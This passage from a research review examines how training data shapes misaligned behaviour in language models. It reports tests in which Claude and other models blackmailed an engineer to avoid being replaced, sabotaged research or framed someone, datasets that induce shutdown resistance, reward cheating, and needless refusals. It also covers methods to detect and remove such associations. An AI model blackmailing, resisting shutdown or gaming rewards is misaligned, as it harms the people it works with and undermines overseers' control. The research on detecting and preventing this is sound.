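Public argument about this hypothesis mostly concerns a test that Anthropic ran in 2025. As Fortune (2025) describes it, Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and learned from emails that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude threatened to reveal the affair 96 per cent of the time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so equally often, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic designed the scenario to pressure the models, and says it has not seen such blackmail in real use.

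Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give Anthropic's explanation. They considered three possibilities:

- **Bad incentives:** the training meant to make Claude behave well had accidentally rewarded this behaviour.
- **Bad generalisation:** Claude had carried over a habit from other training, such as training in technical skills.
- **Gaps in safety training:** Claude had not learned how to behave in such situations, so it fell back on expectations from pretraining.

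They think gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the test the model worked alone and could send emails. They believe Claude treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and continued it the way it expected an AI in such a story to act.

Some of the evidence comes from a test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt called the AI by a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. This suggests that safety training had made good behaviour depend partly on the name. But the model also misbehaved quite often when it was called Claude, so the name was far from enough to ensure good behaviour.

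Kutasov and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning reduced misbehaviour, even in a model without their new training. They take this as evidence against both bad incentives and bad generalisation. But their reinforcement learning used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so the result can't show whether rewards for coding or other work had made the original model misbehave more.

### What reduced the misbehaviour

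If the model was falling back on expectations from pretraining, changing those expectations should help. Kutasov and colleagues used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on machine-written documents that resemble pretraining text. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave, and others were stories about AI characters who followed it. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. After training on a large set of documents and stories, the model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

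The researchers also tried training on conversations. The table shows how this affected Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

| Training added | Tokens | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15 |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3 |
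| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1 |

Training on thousands of examples of an AI resisting temptation in scenarios like the tests had surprisingly little effect unless the AI also explained its values. Kim and Kim's similar finding, that training on specific reasons caused fewer needless refusals than training on stock phrases, may have the same explanation.

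The advice data worked as well as the largest set of scenarios, using about one twenty-eighth as much text. In these conversations the user, not the AI, has the dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

Kutasov and colleagues also added descriptions of tools to the prompts of existing harmlessness tasks. The tools were never useful, but the model's behaviour in the tests improved faster. Co-occurrence may explain part of the original failure. If nearly all examples of good behaviour came from chats without tools, the absence of tools could have become a cue for behaving well.

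The Next Web reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did so partly because they were trained on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

### Was science fiction the source?

None of these experiments traced the blackmail to particular text. Kutasov and colleagues write only that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. In a post on X quoted in Futurism's *Blame Game*, Anthropic said it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

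Others repeated the claim less cautiously. The headline of Leistner (2026), *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, presented the belief as a statement of fact by Anthropic. Marginal Revolution's *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026) quoted the company and added that a positive view of the world had never had a higher social return. Futurism objected that Anthropic was blaming humanity at large for its own product's behaviour.

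The experiment with stories shows that changing a model's expectations about AI can change how it behaves. It doesn't show where the old expectations came from, because the stories could have worked whatever the source. Claude could have learned about blackmail from stories about people, in which an employee who is about to be fired and discovers the boss's secret is a stock character. The test also reads like a thriller, because the emails mention an affair for no obvious reason, which suggests it will matter to the plot.

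Claude might also have worked out that blackmail would help it reach its goal. In one version of the test, its goal was to serve American interests. Kutasov and colleagues print an example of its reasoning, in which Claude argues that it could no longer serve those interests after being shut down, and concludes that it should use the affair. A model could reason this way without having learned from stories about evil machines. But a fictional AI would probably give the same argument, so the example doesn't show which explanation is right.

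Fiction was not especially effective in Tice and colleagues' experiments either. They tried two sets of stories about well-behaved AI, one of which consisted of old novels rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn. The stories reduced misaligned choices much less than documents about specific dilemmas did. This may be because most of a story is about something other than the AI's decisions, or because small models can't generalise from the stories to such different situations.

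A proper test would pretrain one copy of a model without stories about rebellious AI and another without stories about human blackmailers, then give both the same post-training and put them in the fictional office. Tice and colleagues' filtering experiment comes closest, but their models were too small to work as agents.

### The case that later training matters more

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which an AI system called Agent-4 turns against its developers. The group that wrote it has heard many times that such writing could bring about what it describes, and replies in AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. (Tice and colleagues based their question about designing a successor on this scenario.)

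The group argues that post-training influences models much more than pretraining does. Claude behaves like the assistant its developers trained, not like the Terminator, and it cares more about animal welfare than most people who write on the internet. Its faults, such as flattery, usually come from what post-training rewarded. The group expects reinforcement learning on hard problems to make up a growing share of training, and to lead models to pursue success and power whether or not they were trained on stories about AI. The group also points out that one more scenario adds very little to the training data, and that companies could leave such text out if it turned out to be harmful.

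AI Futures Project cites an Anthropic experiment as evidence. Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Claude on invented documents of one of two kinds, stating either that Claude constantly cheats to get a reward or that it never does. The model trained on the first kind cheated more, but simple post-training that addressed its behaviour removed most of the tendency.

Tice and colleagues' results also support the critics. They tested OLMo 3 7B, an ordinary open model of about the same size, and it made misaligned choices 14 per cent of the time on the matching questions, compared with 12 per cent for their model with aligned examples. Conventional training can apparently do about as well, although OLMo 3 had more of this training and differed in other ways. The aligned examples also did not reliably protect against emergent misalignment, since all four models became misaligned after finetuning on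 bad medical, financial or sporting advice.

But the claim that post-training dominates holds only for situations that post-training covers, and the blackmail test seems to have been outside them. When post-training is consistent with several motives, documents can influence which one the model adopts. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical finetuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had trained on beforehand.

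That influence can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which a model chooses crews for trading ships. They trained copies of the model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who either follow a charter of rules or maximise profit, then finetuned them on 8,192 choices that fitted both motives equally well. When the motives conflicted, the copy trained on charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the copy trained on profit documents maximised profit 92 per cent of the time.

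Replacing 164 of the finetuning examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter reduced charter-following from 90 to 13 per cent. Those examples were only 2 per cent of the finetuning data, but no others distinguished the two motives, so their large effect makes sense. More worryingly, the model retained its knowledge of the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

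The documents also worked less well for the two of the charter's seven rules that the finetuning never demonstrated. One model followed these two rules 53 per cent of the time when trained on the documents, compared with 19 per cent without them, and a different model improved only from 26 to 37 per cent. A third model, trained with reinforcement learning instead of finetuning on examples, sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the more profitable crew anyway.

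### Word association or expectations about a character?

In the aligned documents of Tice and colleagues, the AI often considers deceiving people and then decides not to. "AI" and "deceive" therefore appear together in both the aligned and misaligned documents, yet misaligned choices fell to 9 per cent with the aligned set and rose to 51 per cent with the misaligned set. Contiguity between words can't explain this difference, so the model must have learned something about what an AI does in such situations, which is closer to contingency.

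It may still have learned something fairly shallow. The same model wrote all the questions, so the aligned options probably share a style and vocabulary. For example, the aligned option in the question about the successor mentions an "official specification document". A model could learn that passages about AI tend to end with choices that sound like this, and would then do well even on questions without matching documents. OpenAI's results are consistent with this explanation, since the effect faded in tests that looked less like the documents.

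Anthropic's results are harder to explain through shared words. Stories about ordinary conversations and advice to people with dilemmas have little in common with threatening an executive by email, but training on either kind of text made such behaviour rarer. The training more plausibly changed the model's predictions about the character it simulates, as would follow from the persona selection account of Marks and colleagues.

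Cues still affect when that character appears. Changing the AI's name alone made Sonnet 4 behave worse. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on the constitution, but the models still answered differently when asked what "you" think than when asked what Claude thinks. The same gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

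## How can unwanted associations be found before or after training?

Nobody has traced Claude's blackmail to particular texts, and the trillions of tokens that might contain the cause are too many for people to read. Most methods for finding bad associations focus on finetuning datasets because they are much smaller. Developers can inspect the data before training, search the trained model for strange behaviour, or trace a strange behaviour back to the data.

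### Counting before training

The easiest check is to count how often a suspect word appears in the training data, in which datasets, and with what kind of response. Murray and colleagues explained Tülu 3's refusals to discuss the iPhone 13 just by searching the training data for the phone's name. Developers should also count how often the same kind of response appears without the word, since a common response will appear with almost any word.

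Searching is much harder without a particular association in mind. The vocabulary of the larger K2 models allows about 31 billion possible pairs of tokens. Even a statistical test that wrongly flagged only one unrelated pair in a million would produce about 31,000 false alarms.

Counting words can miss an association because many cues are not words. Tülu 3 responded to formal language and page layout, and other models responded to the order of parts of speech. A count can also miss an association when half of it is outside the data being counted. The 90 facts about Hitler contained no politics, so no count of the finetuning data would have connected them with his views.

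Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, count more abstract features. They studied preference data, which pair a chosen reply with a rejected one so that training can make replies like the chosen one more likely. A sparse autoencoder picks out features of each reply, such as a refusal or a religious topic. For each feature, the researchers measure how much more often it appears in the chosen reply than in the rejected one. They then compare one group of similar examples with the rest:

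Δ = average difference inside the group − average difference outside it

This has the same form as contingency. If the chosen replies contain more refusals across all requests, Δ is close to zero. If they contain more refusals mainly when people ask for harmless advice, Δ is large for those requests, which is a warning of needless refusals.

The researchers tested their predictions by training Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, an open preference dataset. Predictions about features across the dataset accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in how much those features changed. Predictions about particular kinds of request, many of which made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data, accounted for 58 per cent. The method also showed that Dolci rewarded some compliance with unsafe requests, and the model's safety score was lower after training.

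The test prompts for the 90 and 58 per cent figures came from Dolci itself. Good predictions on those prompts don't show that the method could have predicted a result like the bird-names one, where the new behaviour concerned subjects that weren't in the data.

### Predicting behaviour from a model's activations

A model's internal activity may reveal associations that neither people nor word counts would notice. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, use it to predict the effect of a dataset without training on it. They run the untrained data through the existing model, record the activations at the last token of each example, and average them separately for each layer. They then ask the model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is, while adding the average to its activations:

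new activation = usual activation + α × average for the dataset

The number α sets the strength of the addition. If the model names pandas more often after the addition, the method predicts that training on the data would give the model a preference for pandas.

The researchers tried this on four datasets designed to pass on a preference without mentioning it. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each favourite.

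| Favourite | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The method's predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom were good. It also predicted a rise for Reagan, but its figure was 22 per cent, while the model named Reagan nearly every time. The prediction for New York was in the wrong direction.

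Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o's reading of the data predicted any of the preferences. The comparison is slightly biased against both methods, because people and language models had already screened the datasets to remove examples with an obvious connection to the favourite.

It is also unclear how a developer would choose the strength α without training the model first. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and used the best result as their prediction. With Reagan, values of 1 and 2 raised the rate to between 15 and 22 per cent, but at 3 the model began to produce nonsense.

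The method is faster than training, taking 449 seconds of computing time for pandas compared with 2,519. As few as four examples were enough to predict some rise in the preference for Reagan, though every example in that dataset carried the preference. Finding a few such examples in a large ordinary dataset would be harder, and the researchers leave this for later work.

### Scoring training data with persona vectors

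The average in that method includes whatever the dataset has in common with all other text. A persona vector isolates one trait by subtraction. To make one for flattery, researchers average a model's activations (its internal numbers) over flattering responses, then subtract the average over responses that do not flatter. The difference is a direction *v* in the model's activations.

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers use these vectors to screen training data. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula for scoring an example:

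score = *v* · [ activations for the training response − activations for the model's own response ]

The dot product measures how far the difference points in the direction of the trait. The formula subtracts the model's own response to the same request because training changes little if the model would already have responded that way. The difference in brackets is therefore rather like the prediction error in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with the training response as the outcome and the model's own response as the prediction.

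Kowal and colleagues tested this score on four datasets, each half normal and half bad. The bad halves contained offensive opinions, harmful medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. The researchers removed the examples with the highest scores for "evil" and retrained the model to see whether it improved.

The scores worked well for opinions and medical advice, where the training examples resemble the behaviour the researchers were trying to prevent. They were less reliable for mathematics, where a wrong answer doesn't look evil even if training on many of them makes a model worse in other ways. A version that leaves out the model's own response takes less computation, but it sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data.

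That lower-compute version did surprisingly well on a collection of real conversations with an assistant. Training on all of them raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 per cent of conversations that looked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8. The differences in "evil" score are small on a scale of 100, so the more useful result may be that the other 95 per cent of the data added so little to instruction-following.

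In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested how well different methods predict the way training a model on one value affects its other values. They trained four models on each of 49 values and measured the effect on 66 values. Among methods based on activations, such as persona vectors, the best had a correlation of 0.45 with the actual effects. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05, so training on one value does not necessarily affect another that sounds similar. A perfect measure of similarity could have reached about 0.89, so even the best of these methods can miss unexpected effects.

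Persona vectors also detect only the traits someone has thought to look for. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight of them to compare two ways of teaching a model false facts, one of which caused misalignment. Only the vector for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, scored the harmful version higher for all seven facts. A developer who wasn't watching for sycophancy would have had little warning. Wang and colleagues' method has the same limitation, because it depends on asking the right test questions.

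### Datasets built to mislead the reader

Ye and colleagues built their collection of 6,575 datasets partly to measure how well anyone can predict such side effects. Each dataset had to make a model show a chosen behaviour more often, read like ordinary post-training data, and surprise a reader who learned its effect.

The search targeted eight behaviours, including encouraging people to drink and drive, resisting shutdown, acting like someone from the 19th century, and favouring academic careers. In the first stage, programs wrote, rewrote or selected datasets of about 150 examples and kept those that did best on quick versions of the criteria. One program made small changes to the most successful datasets in each round. In the second stage, stronger models that had taken no part in the first stage scored the 9,119 candidates again, and 72 per cent passed.

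The resulting datasets can look completely innocent. One consists of advice on recipes and school arithmetic, yet a model trained on it told somebody who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could drive home. The model was very small, with 1.7 billion parameters, and already did poorly on such questions. Its average score for encouraging drink-driving rose from 0.10 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

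The side effects also appeared in other models. When the researchers trained five others on the datasets, 72 per cent of the datasets had the intended effect on all five, as did 53 per cent of the most surprising datasets.

Twenty-five machine-learning researchers then read some of the datasets and chose the side effect of each from the list of eight. The results exclude four who missed an obvious case. An answer was correct if the dataset caused the chosen behaviour. The other 21 people were right 63 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, because most of the datasets caused several of the behaviours.

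These scores are hard to interpret because guessing could also score well. Two thirds of the datasets made the trained model resist shutdown, so always giving that answer would have scored slightly higher than the researchers did. GPT-5.6 Sol gave that answer for most of the datasets whose intended effect it missed. If only the intended behaviour counts as correct, the researchers scored 21 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 57 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol did clearly better than the researchers on both measures, but it was wrong too often to replace testing.

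A real developer would also have no list of eight answers to choose from. When Claude Opus 4.8 could name any four side effects without such a list, one of its guesses fully matched the intended behaviour for only 19 per cent of the collection.

These datasets do not show how common such effects are, because the search selected them for being hard to predict. One of its programs trained models on about 190,000 datasets and contributed about a third of the collection. Some of the effects may also have simpler explanations than they seem to. Ye and colleagues later found that ordinary post-training data could raise some of the behaviours above the thresholds they had used, so they adopted a stricter rule for a second release. Even under that rule, resistance to shutdown appeared with 71 per cent of the datasets they checked. They believe training on their datasets makes the small model more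 likely to engage with questions about being shut down, which it otherwise often answers with disclaimers or stock refusals.

### Searching a finished model for failures

Since nobody can predict every side effect, developers also have to look for them after training. Murray and colleagues' program for doing this, which found the misplaced refusals, jokes and code in commercial models, is called SURF. It needs only a description of the unwanted behaviour and access to the model's answers, so outsiders can use it without seeing the weights or the training data. It works as a loop:

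1. Choose up to five attributes of a prompt from a long list, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "is about cars".
2. Have a language model write a prompt with all of these attributes.
3. Send the prompt to the model under test, and have another model score the answer from 0 to 100 for the unwanted behaviour.
4. Keep the prompts with the highest scores, and make their attributes more likely to come up in the next round.

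The weight of an attribute is the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have it. Suppose that a search for unneeded code has kept three prompts:

| Attributes | Score |
|---|---|
| Formal vocabulary, about cars | 90 |
| Formal vocabulary, in Russian | 70 |
| About cars, very short | 10 |

Formal vocabulary gets a weight of 160, cars 100, Russian 70 and shortness 10, so the next round will use formal vocabulary most often. Cars have a high weight mainly because they appeared once with formal vocabulary, which shows that the program can itself treat a coincidence as a cause. Later rounds usually correct this, because formal prompts about other subjects score well and informal prompts about cars do not.

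A round of SURF usually produces 360 prompts, and a search stabilises after 5 to 15 rounds. Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 searches in parallel because each one tended to find a different group of failures. SURF tests only single messages and can combine only the attributes on its list, which came from Tülu 3's training prompts. So it could easily miss a model that misbehaves only after a particular meaningless word or a long conversation.

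### From a failure back to the data

A second program, TURF, starts with a failure and looks for its source in the training data, if they are available. Before this search, a language model writes ten short descriptions of each request in the data and ten of each response. TURF sorts the request descriptions into 25,000 groups, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same feature.

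TURF first has one model describe a bad answer without being told what is wrong with it. A second model, which is told, picks the descriptions most responsible for the failure. Murray and colleagues split the task because a single model tended to give useless descriptions such as "didn't follow instructions". TURF then retrieves the 1,000 descriptions of training responses most similar to those picked, and counts the features of the corresponding requests. The suspected cue is the feature with the highest count among those in the prompt that led to the bad answer.

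For Tülu 3's habit of writing unneeded code, formal and elaborate vocabulary accompanied 831 of the 1,000. This is strong evidence only if such vocabulary is less common in the rest of the data. An invented dataset of 10,000 examples, 1,000 of which have code in the response, shows why:

| | Formal wording | Polite wording |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with this wording, answered with code | 600 | 800 |
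| Requests with this wording, answered without code | 200 | 7,200 |
| P(code given this wording) | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| P(code given other wording) | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Contingency | 0.71 | 0 |

Polite wording has the higher count among the responses with code only because 80 per cent of all requests are polite, and it doesn't predict code. TURF's count corresponds to the first row, so it measures contiguity. The problem is less serious for TURF because its groups are narrow and few would contain a feature as common as politeness, but a developer should still work out the contingency before concluding that a cue is responsible.

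### Changing only the suspected cue

A large contingency in the data does not prove that the model uses the cue. The direct test is to write pairs of prompts that differ only in the cue and compare the answers:

effect of the cue = P(behaviour given the prompt with the cue) − P(behaviour given the same prompt without it)

A tester can look for an unwanted association in a trained model by comparing its responses to prompts with and without a cue. This measures how much the model's behaviour depends on the cue, rather than how the two are related in the training data. Because the tester decides which prompts have the cue, the subject or difficulty of the question can't explain a difference in the responses. Murray and colleagues ran tests of this kind with LaTeX, the layout of logic questions and rewordings of "Is 2+5=7?". Putting brackets around "2+5", for instance, stopped Claude Haiku 4.5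 from rejecting the sum.

Some cues are hard to change on their own. Translating a question to change its language, for example, also changes every word in it. Tülu 3 gives shorter answers in Malay than in English, which might be because of its finetuning data or because the model is weaker in Malay.

Results from isolated prompts can also exaggerate how often a failure happens in use. When Murray and colleagues put other exchanges before their questions about real inventions, Tülu 3 denied the inventions less often, even if those exchanges were themselves denials. Apparently the model had learned to give denials when a short question had nothing before it, so almost any earlier text weakened the cue.

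### Estimating the influence of one example

Paired prompts can show that a model uses a cue, but not which training examples taught it. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Suppose that training has reached the weights θ with the lowest loss, where the gradient of the loss is zero. Giving an example a small extra weight ε adds ε*g* to the gradient, where *g* is the gradient for that example alone. The weights must then move by Δθ to bring the total back to zero:

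HΔθ + ε*g* = 0, so Δθ = −εH⁻¹*g*

H, the Hessian, is the table of how the gradient changes with each weight. If φ is a number that measures the behaviour of interest, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer, then

change in φ ≈ −ε (gradient of φ)ᵀ H⁻¹ *g*

A positive change means the example encourages the behaviour. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Large networks also rarely reach the exact minimum that the derivation assumes.

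Influence functions tend to favour training examples that share words with the test answer. In one of Kowal and colleagues' tests, a model gave violent advice about revenge and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Standard influence functions traced this answer to features such as legal terms, tax relief and cooking. The researchers' own method, Concept Influence, estimates what increased the strength of the "evil" persona vector instead of what produced those particular words. It traced the answer to material about crime, conspiracy theories and slavery.

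Concept Influence also did better than the standard method when the researchers removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained. Training on all the insecure-code data gave an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, whereas training on a small selection of the highest-ranked examples gave a score about ten times as high. A few examples can therefore cause most of the harm, and averaging over the dataset may hide them.

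This accuracy requires more computing time. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, not counting the time needed to approximate H, while the persona-vector score took 142 seconds and its faster version took 57. The rankings from the two gradient-based methods also had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45 on most of the datasets, so at least one of the methods must often be wrong about which examples matter.

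### Retraining without the data

All these ways of tracing a behaviour identify only possible causes. A training example may resemble the bad answer without having caused it, because the model could have learned the same thing from another dataset or from pretraining. Influence functions come closer to identifying causes, but they estimate the effect of a tiny change to the training data, so their estimates may not hold when a whole group of examples is removed.

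The stronger test is to remove the suspected examples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. Murray and colleagues did this for the phrase "I hope it is correct". The phrase disappeared completely, which ruled out pretraining as its source.

Even retraining without the suspected examples needs a control, because training on less data can change a model whatever the missing examples contained. A fair comparison needs another copy trained with the same number of random examples removed. Results can also vary between runs on the same data. When Ye and colleagues retrained their small model on 540 of their datasets, only 66 per cent passed their strict test for the intended behaviour a second time. If a developer retrains once without the suspected examples and finds no bad behaviour, that could be due to chance.

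Removing a cue before training can also wrongly suggest that it didn't contribute to the behaviour. If two cues always appear together, as in the earlier Rescorla–Wagner example, each can gain half the weight. Removing one before training lets the other gain all of it, so the behaviour may be just as strong.

Deleting a training example removes all of its features at once. If a model stops refusing harmless questions after its safety data is removed, the developer learns that the data caused the refusals, but not whether the cause was the violent words in the requests or the stock opening of the refusals. Kim and Kim could tell that the opening mattered because they kept the requests and changed only the responses. Editing one feature takes more work than deleting examples, but it identifies the association responsible.

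## What prevents or removes unwanted associations?

Once developers know which association causes a bad behaviour, they can change the training examples, the wording of the facts, the updates to the weights, or the prompt that accompanies each example. Each of these has worked at least partly in experiments. But a behaviour that no longer appears in the usual tests can return when a prompt resembles the training data.

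### Removing examples and adding counterexamples

The table compares three ways to break a contingency in an invented dataset of 10,000 conversations, where formal wording predicts a reply in code.

| | Original | Add 13,000 counterexamples | Remove 591 examples | Reword 578 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal wording, code | 600 | 600 | 9 | 22 |
| Formal wording, no code | 200 | 13,200 | 200 | 200 |
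| Other wording, code | 400 | 400 | 400 | 978 |
| Other wording, no code | 8,800 | 8,800 | 8,800 | 8,800 |
| P(code given formal wording) | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| P(code given other wording) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Contingency | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding counterexamples, which are formal requests answered without code, can reduce the association between formal wording and code to zero, but this takes more new examples than the dataset originally contained. Removing formal coding examples takes much less work, but it discards 591 of the 1,000 coding examples, so the model has less to learn programming from. Rewording 578 of the formal coding requests in plain language keeps all the coding examples, although a program that does the rewording may introduce phrases that it overuses.

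In practice, far fewer counterexamples may be enough. A formal request for code contains two cues, the formal wording and the request itself. In the earlier Rescorla–Wagner example, adding cases where the accidental cue appeared without the outcome eventually moved all the weight to the real cue. The overall contingency doesn't have to reach zero if the model can recognise the real cue and trains for long enough. This may be why Xue and colleagues' 248 closely matched harmless requests prevented more false refusals than about 22,000 general ones.

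Removing examples can also remove a lesson the model needs. If a developer deleted every refusal that mentions drugs, the model might stop refusing questions about aspirin but also start helping people make methamphetamine. Murray and colleagues did not see this problem in their experiment on inventions, perhaps because the models had already learned who invented what. Deletion makes most sense when an example is bad in itself, such as the short story in Tülu 3's data that answers a parent's request for advice.

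### Why harmless data may only hide the problem

Developers who can't identify the bad examples often add many good ones. *Conditional misalignment* tested this by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. In the standard test, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when 90 per cent of its finetuning data was insecure code. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25 per cent, and it was still 22 per cent when only a fifth of the data was insecure code.

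In the mixture, the assistant misbehaves every time it writes code and never when it chats, so the contingency between the coding format and misbehaviour is 1. The conversations did not break this contingency because none of them looked like the coding examples. They taught the model when to misbehave, since without them it had no evidence that its misbehaviour should depend on the format. A counterexample has to contain the cue, so here it would be secure code in the same format.

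Training on good data afterwards worked better. When the researchers finetuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, the rate of misaligned answers with the coding prompt fell to 0.41 per cent. This was still about ten times the rate without the prompt, and nearly all the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

The problem can be larger in realistic training. According to *Conditional misalignment*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where the models worked as agents.

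Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably remove smaller habits either. Murray and colleagues tracked several of Tülu 3's habits through its later training, including giving short answers in Malay and leaving out any introduction after the words "Write a Python function". Some habits weakened and others strengthened, but they generally didn't disappear, and the researchers found no simple way to predict the changes.

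### Changing how the text states a fact

Models learn some useful associations in a form they can't apply, and apply others too widely. Rewriting the training text can help with both problems.

Zhang and colleagues recommend replacing plain statements with indirect ones, such as the passages that identify a capital by its colour, when a model can repeat facts but not use them. Their templates need each fact split into three parts, such as France, capital and Paris. Scores on two-step questions rose a lot for the invented countries and less for real facts recently added to Wikipedia, where Llama 3 70B improved from 77.9 to 85.7 per cent.

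Most documents aren't divided into three-part facts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a language model could rewrite ordinary text, but they did not test this. Indirect text also makes a model better at combining claims whether or not they are true, so it would help the model draw conclusions from false ones too.

The opposite problem occurs when a fact leaks into unrelated answers, like the claim about joy that made a model call sand vermilion. Sun and colleagues reduced the leak by adding intermediate explanations, which they call stepping stones, to the text. For example, a rewritten passage might describe joy as warm and bright, then mention a brilliant red pigment before naming vermilion. If the model gave "vermilion" a probability of 1 in 100,000 in the original sentence, the word carried 16.6 bits of surprise. If the explanation raises that probability to 1 in 10, the word carries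 only 3.3 bits, and the words before it carry some of the rest.

The researchers took the four texts that had leaked most for each of their 12 keywords and rewrote them to include explanations. The median leak fell by 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and by about 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. Because these texts were chosen for their unusually large leaks, they would probably have leaked somewhat less on a second attempt anyway. But simply rewording the texts and adding the fact's logical consequences both reduced the leak less, so the explanations seem to have an effect of their own.

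### Changing the updates to the weights

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make a model forget word associations while keeping the text as it was:

1. Finetune the model on plain statements until the loss stops falling.
2. Return the upper two thirds of its layers to their weights from before finetuning.
3. Finetune the whole model again on the same statements.

The idea resembles blocking. Once word associations predict the text well, little error remains from which the model can learn anything else. Resetting the upper layers removes many of those associations and raises the error again, while preserving what the lower layers have learned.

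| Llama 3 8B, correct answers (%) | Ordinary finetuning | With the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, simple question | 100 | 100 |
| Invented facts, multiple choice | 58.2 | 71.3 |
| Invented facts, two-step question | 38.8 | 51.2 |
| Recent Wikipedia facts, two-step question | 61.3 | 66.2 |
| Wikipedia articles, several-step question | 30.9 | 33.0 |

The gains are much smaller than those from indirect text, especially for real facts. But the reset works on ordinary articles, so nobody has to rewrite them.

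Sun and colleagues found a stranger method by accident. They discarded the largest 8 per cent of the weight changes from an update and kept the rest. Researchers who want to simplify an update often keep only the largest changes, since these usually contain most of what the model has learned. In PaLM 2, Sun and colleagues' method reduced the median leak by 96 per cent, while the model still remembered the new text and predicted Wikipedia articles as well as before. Gemma and Llama gave similar results. Discarding only the largest 4 per cent had a mild effect.

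Nobody has explained why this works. Perhaps the largest changes affect weights that many contexts share, such as those for any question about colour, while smaller changes are enough to store one passage. The experiments involved single texts about colours, places, jobs and foods, so they don't show whether the method would stop a model from generalising a harmful trait. A leak cut to 4 per cent of its original size can still be large. A word that had become 1,000 times as likely as before training would still be 40 times as likely.

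### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting leaves the bad answers in the training data but changes the prompts to ask for the bad behaviour. Developers then leave out that request when people use the model. Two groups worked on this idea at the same time, and both used the name for their papers.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first finetuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers with two harmless traits that always occurred together: they were in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Ordinary finetuning taught the model both traits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the finetuned model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. A prompt about capitals had the opposite effect.

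They then used the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training on insecure code. The model still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The same sentence also reduced misalignment from a dataset in which the assistant expresses unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Without it, that dataset had made models misaligned, although nothing in the data was harmful.

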